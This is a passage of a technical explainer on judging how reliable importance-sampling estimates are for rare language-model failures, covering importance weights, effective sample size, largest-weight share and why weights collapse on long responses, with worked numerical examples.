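# Diagnosing importance-sampling reliability: effective sample size, largest-weight share and Pareto tail estimates for rare language-model failures

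## What is importance sampling, and what is a weight?

Importance sampling estimates a property of one probability distribution using samples from another. Physicists had early versions of it by 1949, and statisticians took it up in the 1970s. More recently, researchers have used it to estimate how often a language model gives a response that it should almost never give. They sample from a second model that fails more often, and correct for the substitution by attaching a weight to each response. A few of these weights can dominate the estimate, making it unreliable even though the number looks normal. To detect this, practitioners compute the effective sample size, the largest weight's share of the total, and an estimate of how heavy the tail of the weights is.

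A language model builds a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The goal is to estimate μ, the probability that the response to one fixed prompt is a failure. The evaluator decides what counts as a failure, such as a harmful answer, a fabricated fact or a command that deletes a database, and an automated judge usually classifies the responses.

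Very small values of μ matter because language models handle so many messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that rate, a behaviour with probability $10^{-6}$ occurs thousands of times a day. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, argues that a model may receive far more inputs in deployment than in training, so training cannot be relied on to make a behaviour rare enough if even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

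### Counting failures directly

The obvious way to estimate μ is direct sampling, which means drawing N responses from the model, counting the failures and dividing by N. If μ is $10^{-4}$ and N is 1,000, the average number of failures is Nμ = 0.1, so about nine runs in ten contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. The other runs, nearly all of which contain exactly one failure, give an estimate of at least $10^{-3}$, which is ten times μ.

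The relative standard error (the standard error of the estimate divided by the quantity itself) puts a number on this. For direct sampling it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{N\mu}}$$

which comes to about 3.2, or 320%, in the case above. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on the method, turns the formula into a rule of thumb: a relative error of 10% takes about 100/μ samples. That is a million responses for a failure of probability $10^{-4}$, and $10^{11}$ for one of probability $10^{-9}$. Liu and colleagues give a lower figure, around $10^6$ samples for an event of probability $10^{-5}$, but that buys only about ten failures and a relative error of roughly 32%. Whether this is good enough depends on whether the evaluator wants two significant figures or just the order of magnitude.

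Below a probability of about 1/N, direct sampling stops being informative altogether. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that the sample mean is then almost always zero, and so cannot separate a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. (They study a model that answers deterministically while its inputs vary at random. The arithmetic is the same.)

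Real models have failures in this range. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B picked the most probable token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. So for many of these requests the failure probability is small but clearly not zero, and drawing 10,000 responses per request to find that out takes a lot of computation.

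### Sampling from a different model

Importance sampling estimates a model's failure probability using responses drawn from a different distribution. The *target model* is the model being evaluated, which produces a response x with probability p(x). The *proposal* is the distribution the responses are drawn from, which produces x with probability q(x). It is usually the target model made to fail more often by steering its internal activations, changing its prompt or fine-tuning it. A *hit* is a sampled response that counts as a failure.

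Counting hits from the proposal would overstate the target's failure rate, often enormously. The correction is the *importance weight*,

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

A response that the proposal produces a hundred times as often as the target does has a weight of 0.01, so a hundred such responses count as one. The estimate of μ adds up the weights of the hits and divides by the number of all responses, hits or not:

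$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{hits}} w(x_i)$$

The *event weight* of a response is its importance weight if the response is a hit and zero otherwise. The estimate is the average event weight over all responses.

The expected event weight of one response from the proposal is the sum, over all possible failures x, of q(x) · p(x)/q(x). The q(x) cancels, leaving the sum of p(x) over all failures, which is μ by definition. So the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals μ, however crude the proposal. But an unbiased estimator can still fall well short of μ in most runs and greatly overshoot it in a few.

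With language models, the weights can be computed exactly. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the model already computes those probabilities to generate text. The weight is therefore the product, over all tokens, of the target probability divided by the proposal probability. Suppose a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.8 under the target and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 under the proposal. The ratios are 1.25, 0.02 and 1, and the weight is 0.025. In practice, one sums the log-probabilities under each model, subtracts the proposal's sum from the target's and exponentiates the result, because the probability of a long response is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. Both sets of probabilities have to reflect the sampling settings, such as temperature, or the weights will correct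 towards a different distribution from the one the target model samples from.

Angell and colleagues build their proposals by steering the target model, so they assume access to its parameters, which an outside evaluator may lack. They leave to future work any method that needs only prefilled text and the model's output probabilities.

### The self-normalised version

In much of statistics nobody can compute p(x) exactly. Bayesian statisticians, for instance, often know their target distribution only up to an unknown constant factor, and that factor would carry straight through into the estimate. The usual fix is to divide by the sum of all the weights instead of by N:

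$$\tilde\mu = \frac{\sum_{\text{hits}} w(x_i)}{\sum_{\text{all}} w(x_i)}$$

Any constant factor now appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. *Optimality in importance sampling* (LLorente and Martino, 2025) describes the advantages and disadvantages of this self-normalised estimator. It is biased for any finite sample, although the error vanishes as N grows. It always stays within the range of the quantity it averages, so an estimated probability lies between 0 and 1. The standard estimator can exceed 1 if a single event weight is large enough.

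A language model with exact token probabilities has no unknown normalising constant, so the standard form is the natural choice. However, much of the advice on weight diagnostics comes from people who work with the self-normalised form, where every sample's weight affects the estimate, whereas the standard form uses only the weights of the failures.

The two forms also place different conditions on the proposal. Owen states that the standard estimator needs q(x) to be positive for every failure that the target can produce. If the proposal can never generate some kind of failure, the estimate will omit that kind no matter how many samples are drawn. The self-normalised form needs q(x) to be positive for every response that the target can produce, failure or not. Angell and colleagues use the standard estimator but adopt this stricter condition, which is safe though unnecessary.

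A language model ordinarily gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability, so either condition holds in theory. Generating from the proposal with a setting that discards unlikely tokens can break it, because q(x) is then exactly zero for many responses. A more common problem is that q(x) is positive but far too small. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. The proposal fails often, but rarely in some of the ways that the target does. When one of those failures does appear in the sample, it has a very large weight.

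### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal for the standard estimator is the target model restricted to its failures, which it produces in the same proportions as the target does. That means q(x) = p(x)/μ for failures and zero for everything else. Every event weight is then p(x) divided by p(x)/μ, which is μ, so a single response would give the exact answer.

Evaluators cannot use this proposal because, as Llorente and Martino note, its normalising constant is the quantity they are trying to estimate. It is still useful as a standard for judging other proposals. A good proposal raises the probability of every failure by about the same factor, so that the event weights are nearly equal. Yang and colleagues describe the design problem for language models in these terms. Raising the probability of every failure evenly is harder than raising the overall failure rate.

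Owen gives an identity for the variance that makes this precise. Let $\bar w$ be the average weight of a failing response when the *target* produces the failures. The relative standard error of the standard estimator then works out as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\bar w}{\mu}-1\right)}$$

When every weight is 1, as in sampling from the target itself, the formula reduces to the one for direct sampling. It gives zero when every event weight is μ. For the same number of responses, importance sampling is more precise than direct sampling exactly when $\bar w$ is below 1. However, $\bar w$ is an average over failures sampled from the target, and the evaluator has only failures sampled from the proposal.

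The self-normalised estimator cannot use the same ideal proposal. If the proposal produces only failures, the numerator and denominator are equal and the estimate is 1, whatever the value of μ. The sample must also include some ordinary responses for comparison, and Owen notes that the best proposal for this estimator produces a rare event only half the time. Even with that proposal, the relative standard error is about 2/√N, or 6% for 1,000 responses.

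A project-scheduling example from the same lecture shows how much importance sampling depends on the proposal. The goal is to estimate the probability that a project with ten tasks of random duration takes more than 70 days. Direct simulation produced two such cases in 10,000 runs. Owen first tried a proposal that multiplied the average duration of every task by four, and one observation out of 10,000 had 43% of the weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain on which any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 simulations, this gave an estimate of $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ with a relative standard error of about 1%, and a variance about 1,200 times smaller than direct sampling would have had. The two cases from direct simulation had suggested a probability about six times too high. Both proposals made late projects much more common, but the first did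 so partly by lengthening tasks that had little to do with lateness.

### A running example

In this invented example, an evaluator draws 1,000 responses from a proposal, and 20 of them are hits.

| Responses | Number | Importance weight of each | Event weight of each | Sum of importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Hits | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Hits | 3 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
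| Hits | 15 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.018 |
| Not failures | 490 | 1.9 | 0 | 931 |
| Not failures | 490 | 0.14 | 0 | 68.6 |

The weights of the hits add up to 0.100, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$. The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of all the weights, 999.7, and is the same to two figures. The proposal failed in 2% of its responses, about 200 times the estimated rate for the target.

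This amplification was very uneven. The proposal produces each of the fifteen lightest hits about 830 times as often as the target does, but the heaviest hit only about 17 times as often. If all twenty hits had weighed 0.005, the estimate would have been the same $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$. A proposal that always gave such even event weights would have a relative standard error of about 22%, compared with 320% for direct sampling with the same number of responses. The question is how much of that improvement remains when the event weights range from 0.0012 to 0.060.

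In the extreme case, called weight collapse, one or a few weights make up most of the total. The three diagnostics test for this in different ways. Effective sample size converts a set of unequal weights into an equivalent number of equally weighted samples, and is meant to detect precision lost to the inequality. The largest-weight share is the largest weight divided by the sum of the weights, and is meant to detect an estimate that depends heavily on a single response. The Pareto tail estimate, k-hat, comes from fitting a standard model of extreme values to the largest weights. It is meant to detect a tail so heavy that further sampling could produce a weight larger than any seen so far. An evaluator can apply each diagnostic to all 1,000 importance weights or only to those of the 20 hits.

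## Why do weights collapse on long texts?

The weight of a response is a product of token ratios, so tiny differences between the target and the proposal compound over a long text. If the target gives every token of a 500-token response 1% more probability than the proposal does, the weight is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. With 1% less probability per token, it is about 0.0066. The same product appears in reinforcement learning when a language model is trained on responses from an older version of itself. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the established name "curse of the horizon" for this problem and explains that small shifts in token probabilities make the weights of whole responses heavy-tailed, so a few responses dominate each training update.

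### The log-weight as a sum

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over the T tokens of the response:

$$\log w(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before token t. Suppose the T log-ratios are independent and each has standard deviation σ when the responses come from the proposal. The variances of independent terms add, so the log-weight has variance $s^2 = T\sigma^2$. The log-weight is also roughly normal because it is a sum of many independent terms, so the weight is roughly log-normal.

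The average weight under the proposal is 1, by the same cancellation that makes the standard estimator unbiased. If the weight is log-normal, the mean of the log-weight must therefore be $-s^2/2$, and the average squared weight is $\exp(s^2)$. The expected fraction of useful samples is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight (the ratio behind effective sample size), so it equals $\exp(-s^2)$.

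With σ = 0.1, the two models typically differ by about 10% on the probability of a token. The calculation then gives:

| Tokens | Variance of the log-weight, $s^2$ | Median weight | Useful fraction, $\exp(-s^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.082 | 0.0067 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |

A thousand responses are therefore equivalent to about 370 equally weighted ones at 100 tokens, about 7 at 500 tokens and 0.045 at 1,000 tokens. An effective sample size computed from actual weights is never below 1, but the formula can give a lower value because it averages over everything the proposal can produce, including responses too rare to turn up in 1,000 draws. At 1,000 tokens, half of the average weight comes from responses with weights above 148, which the proposal produces about once in 1,300 draws.

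### What the calculation assumes

The independence assumption is partly correct. Under the proposal, the next token's ratio averages exactly 1 whatever the text so far, so a high ratio at one token does not make the next ratio higher on average. But the spread of the ratios depends on the text so far. Once a refusal has begun, the two models may assign similar probabilities to nearly every token, whereas in the middle of a harmful answer their probabilities may differ for most tokens.

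This matters because the largest variances dominate the average squared weight. Suppose half of the responses have $s^2 = 5$ and the other half have $s^2 = 15$. The average variance is still 10, but the average squared weight rises from 22,026 to about 1.6 million, so the useful fraction is 74 times smaller.

The steered and original models may also disagree on only a few tokens. If steering changes whether a response opens with a refusal but has little effect afterwards, the variance of the log-weight hardly grows with length, and the weights are not much worse for long responses than for short ones. A sum dominated by a few terms may also be far from normal, so $\exp(-s^2)$ can be too high or too low.

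### How many samples are enough?

A useful fraction of 0.000045 suggests that an evaluator needs at least 1/0.000045, or about 22,000, responses of 1,000 tokens. That figure comes from the variance of the weights, and it can be far too pessimistic. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a different answer, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from target to proposal:

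$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This is the average log-weight of responses drawn from the *target*. They prove that the number of samples needed is roughly $\exp(D)$ if the log-weights of the target's responses cluster around their average. With many more samples than this, the estimate is close to the truth with high probability. With far fewer, the estimate is very probably too low for some functions. The simplest of these is the constant 1, whose estimate is the average weight.

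If the target's typical responses have weights near $\exp(D)$, the proposal produces such responses with a total probability of only about $\exp(-D)$, so it takes about $\exp(D)$ draws to see one.

In the log-normal case, the log-weight has mean $-s^2/2$ under the proposal and $s^2/2$ under the target, so D is $s^2/2$. At 1,000 tokens, the theorem suggests that about $\exp(5) = 148$ samples are needed, while the variance suggests $\exp(10) = 22{,}026$.

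Neither number guarantees a precise estimate. With 22,026 samples, the relative standard error of the average weight is about 100%, and reducing it to 10% takes a hundred times as many. The variance calculation bounds the mean squared error, which includes the rare runs that overshoot enormously. The figure of 148 only marks, on a logarithmic scale, where the estimate stops being hopeless. The transition is wide, from about 6 samples to about 3,500, because one standard deviation of the log-weight corresponds to a factor of 24 in sample size. Chatterjee and Diaconis caution that they did not try to find the best error bounds. In this example, their bound on the expected error at 22,026 samples is about 1.2 times the true value, which is too large to be useful. The theorem is better for explaining how the required sample grows with length than for deciding when to stop sampling.

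One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples resembles a 100-token text with a two-word vocabulary. It consists of 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time under the target and 50% of the time under the proposal. Their formulas give a required sample size of about 3,700 from the divergence and about 2.8 million from the variance.

The two criteria can differ without limit. According to *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), this is because the variance squares rare, very large weights, while the divergence averages their logarithms. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that the mean squared error can be infinite even when the average absolute error is moderate.

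### Applying the theorem to failures

Everything so far concerns the weights of all responses, but the standard estimator of μ uses only the weights of hits. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a version of the theorem for this case. Let A be the set of failures, $p_A$ the target restricted to A (the ideal proposal of the previous section) and $q_A$ the proposal restricted to A. The number of samples needed to get the *ratio* of estimate to truth right is about $\exp(D(p_A\,\|\,q))$. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, derive an identity that splits this divergence in two:

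$$D(p_A\,\|\,q)=-\log q(A)+D(p_A\,\|\,q_A)$$

The required sample size is therefore the average number of responses per hit, 1/q(A), multiplied by the exponential of the mismatch within A. Direct sampling has no mismatch and needs about 1/μ responses. A proposal with a hit rate of 2% averages 50 responses per hit, so raising the hit rate further can reduce the required sample by at most a factor of 50. The mismatch has no upper limit and can grow with the length of the text.

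Suppose an evaluator steers the model harder, raising the hit rate from 2% to 80% but doubling the standard deviation of the token log-ratios among hits from 0.05 to 0.1. For failures of 1,000 tokens, the mismatch rises from 1.25 to 5 under the normal approximation. The required sample rises slightly, from about 175 to about 185, even though hits are forty times as frequent. For failures of 2,000 tokens, it rises from about 610 to about 27,500, so the stronger steering makes the estimate much worse.

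In the running example, the 20 hits give an estimated mismatch of 1.28 and hence a required sample of about 180. This doesn't establish that 1,000 responses are enough, because the mismatch is an average over the target's failures and is estimated here from the same few weights as μ. If the proposal has missed an important kind of failure, both estimates are wrong. Chatterjee and Diaconis expect estimated divergences to be unreliable as diagnostics for this reason.

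Beh and colleagues also replace the approximate threshold with an exact condition, for a sequence of problems in which the event may become rarer as the sample grows. The estimate converges to the truth, in relative terms, if and only if w(x)/(nμ) tends to zero in probability, where x is a failure drawn from the target and n is the number of samples. This ratio is the amount that one such failure would add to the estimate if the proposal produced it, as a fraction of μ. So almost any failure that the target is likely to produce must have little effect on the estimate when it is sampled.

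Having many hits is not enough to ensure this. Take a target with μ = $10^{-4}$ and two equally common kinds of failure, and compare two proposals:

- An even proposal produces each kind in 1% of its responses. Every hit weighs 0.005 and, in a sample of 1,000, adds 5% of μ to the estimate.
- A lopsided proposal fails 80% of the time but produces one of the two kinds in only 0.08% of its responses. A hit of that neglected kind weighs 0.0625 and adds 62.5% of μ.

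The lopsided proposal yields about 800 hits instead of 20. But in 45% of runs it produces no failures of the neglected kind, and the estimate is then about half of μ. Choosing by divergence would lead to the wrong proposal here, because the required sample it implies is about 20 for the lopsided proposal and 50 for the even one. This does not contradict the theorem, because the log-weights of the target's failures fall into two widely separated groups rather than clustering around their average.

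Rarity alone need not make a very large sample necessary. Beh and colleagues study the probability μ that a normally distributed quantity exceeds a high threshold. Their proposal is a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the failures. As the threshold rises and μ tends to zero, the divergence between the failures and the proposal settles at about 0.42, so the sample need not grow in proportion to 1/μ. But the proposal's tails are so thin that the event weights have infinite variance once the event is rare enough. They conjecture that direct sampling may converge faster than importance sampling when the sample is large enough for both methods to work.

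### Collapse in weather forecasting

Meteorologists encountered weight collapse well before anyone used importance sampling on language models. A particle filter tracks a changing system, such as the atmosphere, by simulating many copies of it (the particles) and weighting each copy by how well it fits the latest observations. The forecast is the proposal, and the forecast corrected by the observations is the target. If the errors in different observations are independent, each observation multiplies the weight by a factor, much as each token does in a text.

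Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, prove that the largest weight's share of the total tends to 1 as the number of dimensions grows, unless the number of particles grows extremely fast. In one set of simulations, the largest share still moved towards 1 when they raised the dimension from 10 to 50 to 100 and the number of particles from 316 to 17,676 to 100,000. Assuming heavy-tailed observation errors, which others had proposed as a remedy, only slowed the collapse.

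*Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) explains the collapse by comparing the two largest weights. If the log-weights of N samples are normal with standard deviation s, the largest weight is $e^{sg}$ times the second largest, where g is the gap between the two largest of N standard normal draws. This gap is of order $1/\sqrt{2\log N}$, which is about 0.27 for 1,000 samples and shrinks very slowly as N grows, while s grows with the square root of the dimension, here the number of tokens. If each token contributes a standard deviation of 0.1 to the log-weight, the largest weight is roughly 2.3 times the second largest at 1,000 tokens and roughly 15 times at 10,000 tokens.

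Snyder, in *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*, reviews a formula for the largest share $w_{\max}$ when s is large:

$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{w_{\max}}\right]\approx 1+\frac{\sqrt{2\log N}}{s}$$

For 1,000 responses of 10,000 tokens this is about 1.37, meaning a single response has around 73% of the total weight. At 1,000 tokens, s is too small for the formula to apply. To hold the largest share constant, N has to grow as $\exp(s^2/2)$, the same rate that Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem gives in the log-normal case. The required N quickly becomes impractical. *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) reports that a simple 200-dimensional problem requires at least $10^{11}$ particles.

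Snyder compares the standard method with an improved proposal that uses the new observations when generating particles. The improved proposal gives a smaller $s$ for the same problem, and so less collapse, but the required number of particles still grows exponentially in $s^2$.

Collapse depends on the variance of the log-weight, and dimension is only a proxy for it. Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008), in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, show that the relevant quantity is an effective dimension, in which each component contributes according to its variance. If these contributions have a finite sum, the weights do not collapse, however many components there are. For a language model, this corresponds to a text in which the proposal and the target disagree on only a limited number of tokens. Snyder adds that dependence between components can reduce collapse,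 because the log-weight then behaves as though it had fewer terms, with a shorter tail toward large weights.

### Why a collapsed estimate is usually too low

Much of an unbiased estimator's average may come from responses that have very large weights but that the proposal almost never produces. When this happens, most runs miss those responses and give estimates that are too low, while a few runs sample one and give estimates that are far too high.

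Suppose, in a variation on the running example, that μ is $1.0\times10^{-4}$, of which $4\times10^{-5}$ comes from failures that the proposal produces often. The remaining $6\times10^{-5}$ comes from one kind of failure that the proposal produces with probability 0.0002, so each hit of this kind has weight 0.3. In 82% of runs with 1,000 responses, this kind does not appear, and the estimate is about $4\times10^{-5}$. A run with one such hit gives about $3.4\times10^{-4}$. The estimates average out to μ over many runs, but an evaluator who does only one run will most likely report a failure probability 2.5 times too low and see no sign of the error in the sample.

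Longer texts increase the skew. In the log-normal calculation with 1,000 tokens, about 46% of samples of 1,000 responses contain none of the responses that supply half of the average weight. At 10,000 tokens, the proposal produces such a response with probability below $10^{-23}$, so almost every sample contains none. *Ensemble Kalman methods for high-dimensional hierarchical dynamic space-time models* (2017) reports simulations in which the distribution of an unbiased importance-sampling estimate also becomes more skewed as the dimension increases.

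The usual error bar doesn't reveal the collapse, because it is computed from the same weights. In the coin example, Chatterjee and Diaconis estimated the average weight, which they knew to be 1. Nearly all the sampled weights were close to zero, so the estimated standard error stayed small even where the actual error was large. This is partly why they propose using the largest weight's share instead. In safety testing, a collapsed estimate usually makes the model look safer than it is.

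### Measurements from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning offers a partial check on the normal approximation. To save time, developers often let one copy of the model generate responses while another learns from them. The generating copy's parameters become outdated, and importance weights correct for the difference. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, kept the generating copy at its initial parameters for 40 training steps and tracked the weights as the learning copy's parameters changed.

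On Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the effective sample size fell below half of the batch at step 11, while the normal approximation predicted step 14. The average log-ratio per token was −0.15 by then, but under a normal distribution it could have reached −0.35 before the effective sample size fell that far. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to a heavy tail, with most tokens keeping a ratio near 1 and the disagreement concentrated in relatively few. From step 11 on, training with importance weights also drifted away from training on fresh responses.

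The experiment used token-level training weights, not estimates of rare events. Each token had its own weight, so the experiment tests whether single log-ratios are normal, and their sum over a long response could be closer to normal. Still, the normal approximation was too optimistic even before any weights were multiplied along the text.

Huang and colleagues measured the weights of whole responses, which are closer to what an evaluator uses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, using responses generated by a copy up to ten updates behind the one being trained, and capped each response's weight at 8 in the updates. The effective sample size still collapsed, followed by a sharp rise in the divergence between the two copies and a sharp fall in accuracy. They calculated the effective sample size over all sampled responses, so it measures how much the two copies overlap, not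 how even the weights are within a rare set of failures.

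## What does effective sample size measure?

The effective sample size, or ESS, of N weighted samples is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when only one of them is above zero. If k weights are equal and the rest are zero, it equals k. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change it. An equivalent formula is $N/(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)$, where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean.

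*Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) interprets ESS in terms of drawing pairs of samples with replacement, where each draw picks a sample with probability proportional to its weight. ESS is the average number of pairs you have to draw to get one in which both members are the same sample.

An evaluator can put two sets of weights into the formula. The *full-sample ESS* uses the importance weights of all responses. The *event ESS* uses the event weights, which are zero for every response that is not a failure. In the running example, the full-sample ESS is about 562 out of 1,000, which looks healthy, but the event ESS is only about 2.65. The event ESS is the relevant measure for the standard estimate of μ.

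### From surveys to importance sampling

The formula comes from survey statistics. In a 1965 book, Leslie Kish defined the design effect of a survey as the variance of its estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. The effective sample size is the number of respondents divided by the design effect. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people and gives half of them a weight of 0.5, because their age group is overrepresented, and the other half a weight of 1.5. The design effect is 1.25, so the survey is as precise as a simple random sample of 800. Physicists who use the formula still credit Kish, as in *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) and *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide to reusing samples from gravitational-wave analyses.

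Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, repeat an argument from Owen's textbook that shows when the formula is exact. If we average N independent quantities with the same variance σ², using fixed weights, the weighted average has variance σ²/ESS, the same as a plain average of ESS quantities. This is roughly the pollster's situation if opinions vary about as much in one age group as in another.

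Importance sampling breaks both conditions because the weights are random and depend on the same response as the quantity being averaged. This dependence can be very strong when that quantity is whether the response failed. In the running example, no hit weighs more than 0.06, while the other responses weigh about 1 on average.

Kong carried the idea over to importance sampling in a 1992 technical report, and Kong, Liu and Wong applied it to a missing-data problem in 1994. They defined ESS by comparing the self-normalised estimator with direct sampling:

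$$\mathrm{ESS}=N\,\frac{\text{variance of direct sampling with } N \text{ samples}}{\text{variance of the self-normalised estimator with } N \text{ samples}}$$

By this definition, an ESS of 300 means that the weighted sample gives an estimate with the same variance as one from 300 draws from the target. Practitioners usually can't compute either variance exactly, so they use the weight formula as an approximation. Elvira and colleagues estimate that thousands of publications do so.

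### The derivation, and the step that drops the event

Let h(x) be the function to average over the target. Here h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so its average is μ. $E_p$ and $E_q$ denote averages over responses from the target and the proposal, respectively. The derivation below follows the reconstruction by Elvira and colleagues, with some of the algebra condensed.

1. **Ignore the bias (approximation).** The self-normalised estimator is biased in finite samples, so its mean squared error exceeds its variance. The definition uses only the variance, which makes ESS too high when N is small.

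2. **Linearise the ratio (approximation).** The estimator is one random average divided by another. Expanding the ratio around its expected value gives a variance of about
$$\frac{1}{N}\,E_p\!\left[w\,(h-\mu)^2\right]$$

3. **Separate the weight from the function (approximation).** Replace the average of the product by the product of the averages:
$$E_p\!\left[w\,(h-\mu)^2\right]\approx E_p[w]\;E_p\!\left[(h-\mu)^2\right]$$
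The second factor is the variance of h under the target. Direct sampling has the same factor in its own variance, so it cancels, and ESS becomes $N/E_p[w]$. The function h has disappeared.

4. **Rewrite the average weight (exact).** Averaging w over the target is the same as averaging w² over the proposal, which is 1 plus the variance of w. So ESS is about $N/(1+\mathrm{Var}_q[w])$. Kong's derivation ends here.

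5. **Use the sample (approximation).** Replace the averages by sample averages, and the formula at the start of this section follows.

Elvira and colleagues looked for a published version of the last step of the derivation and found only a 2010 blog post by their co-author Robert. They also object that the derivation assumes a normalised target and then drops the assumption at the end. This matters little for language models, whose token probabilities are already normalised.

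The error comes from step 3, which discards the covariance, over the target's responses, between the weight and $(h-\mu)^2$. Kong, Liu and Wong acknowledged that nothing guarantees this term is small, but they liked having a single number that applies to every function. Huang and colleagues, who use ESS in reinforcement learning, similarly say that the weights should be only weakly correlated with the quantities being averaged. They shrink the learning rate in proportion to the square root of ESS divided by the batch size. The average they estimate is a training gradient, to which every response can contribute.

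For a rare event, $(h-\mu)^2$ is almost 1 for failures and only μ² for everything else. Let $\bar w$ again be the average weight of the target's failures, and let $\bar w_0$ be the average weight of its other responses. Up to negligible terms,

$$E_p\!\left[w\,(h-\mu)^2\right]\approx\mu\,(\bar w+\mu\,\bar w_0)$$

Step 3 replaces the bracket with $E_p[w]$. Nearly all of the target's responses are ordinary, so $E_p[w]$ is usually close to $\bar w_0$. The formula therefore uses the weights of ordinary responses in place of the weights of failures.

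In the running example, the sample gives $\bar w\approx0.038$ for failures and 1.78 for all responses. Dividing 1,000 by 1.78 gives the full-sample ESS of 562, whereas keeping the function in the calculation gives more than 26,000. The full-sample figure is therefore about 47 times too low by Kong's definition.

Even 26,000 direct samples would give an imprecise estimate when only one response in 10,000 is a failure, because they would contain between two and three failures on average. An ESS of 562 sounds reassuring only because 562 samples would be plenty for estimating something common.

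Elvira and colleagues give an example in which the problem comes entirely from the unit ESS uses, a draw from the target. The target and the proposal are both a standard normal distribution, so every weight is 1 and ESS equals N by both the formula and the definition. The quantity to estimate is the probability that a draw lies further than some cutoff from zero. As the cutoff rises, the relative error grows without limit while ESS stays at N. At a cutoff of 4, the probability is about $6\times10^{-5}$, and 1,000 samples give a relative standard error of about 400%.

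### The event version

As a remedy, Elvira and colleagues propose multiplying each weight by |h(x)| before applying the formula. Owen's textbook has the same function-specific form. When h marks failures, these products are the event weights, and the result is the event ESS. Liu and colleagues report this version in their language-model experiments and set it to zero when a run has no hits.

For the standard estimator, the event ESS has an exact relation to the usual error bar. Let $y_i$ be the event weights, so that $\hat\mu$ is their average. The plug-in standard error is the standard deviation of the $y_i$ (dividing by N) over √N. Squaring it and dividing by $\hat\mu^2$ gives

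$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum y_i^2-\hat\mu^2}{\hat\mu^2}=\frac{\sum y_i^2}{\left(\sum y_i\right)^2}-\frac{1}{N}$$

and therefore

$$\text{relative standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\mathrm{ESS}_{\text{event}}}-\frac{1}{N}}$$

This identity holds without any assumption about how the weights relate to failures, because each $y_i$ already reflects whether the response failed. (Software that divides by N − 1 gives a figure larger by a factor of $\sqrt{N/(N-1)}$, which is negligible at N = 1,000.) Elvira and colleagues derive the same expression geometrically, as the Euclidean distance between the normalised weights and N equal weights.

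So the event ESS and the relative standard error give the same information. When N is large, an event ESS of 100 means a relative standard error of about 10%, and an event ESS of 10 means about 32%. An evaluator who already reports a standard error learns nothing new from the event ESS, though readers may be less likely to overlook "2.65 effective failures" than an error bar.

In the running example, the event weights add up to 0.100 and their squares to 0.00377. The event ESS is 0.01/0.00377, or 2.65, and the relative standard error is $\sqrt{0.377-0.001}$, or about 61%. The twenty hits carry about as much information as two or three equally weighted ones.

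The 61% error bar is itself unreliable because it depends on the sum of the squared event weights, and the heaviest hit supplies about 95% of that sum. Applying the ESS formula to the squared event weights gives 1.1, so the error bar is effectively based on little more than one response.

### Hits as a baseline

Under direct sampling every importance weight is 1, so the event weights are 1 for hits and 0 for everything else, and the event ESS is the number of hits. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) has an example with the same structure, about the tail of a normal distribution above 5, where ESS equals the number of samples with non-zero weight.

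This gives a baseline that any proposal should beat, namely the Nμ hits that direct sampling would produce on average from the same number of responses. A little algebra turns the comparison into a familiar condition:

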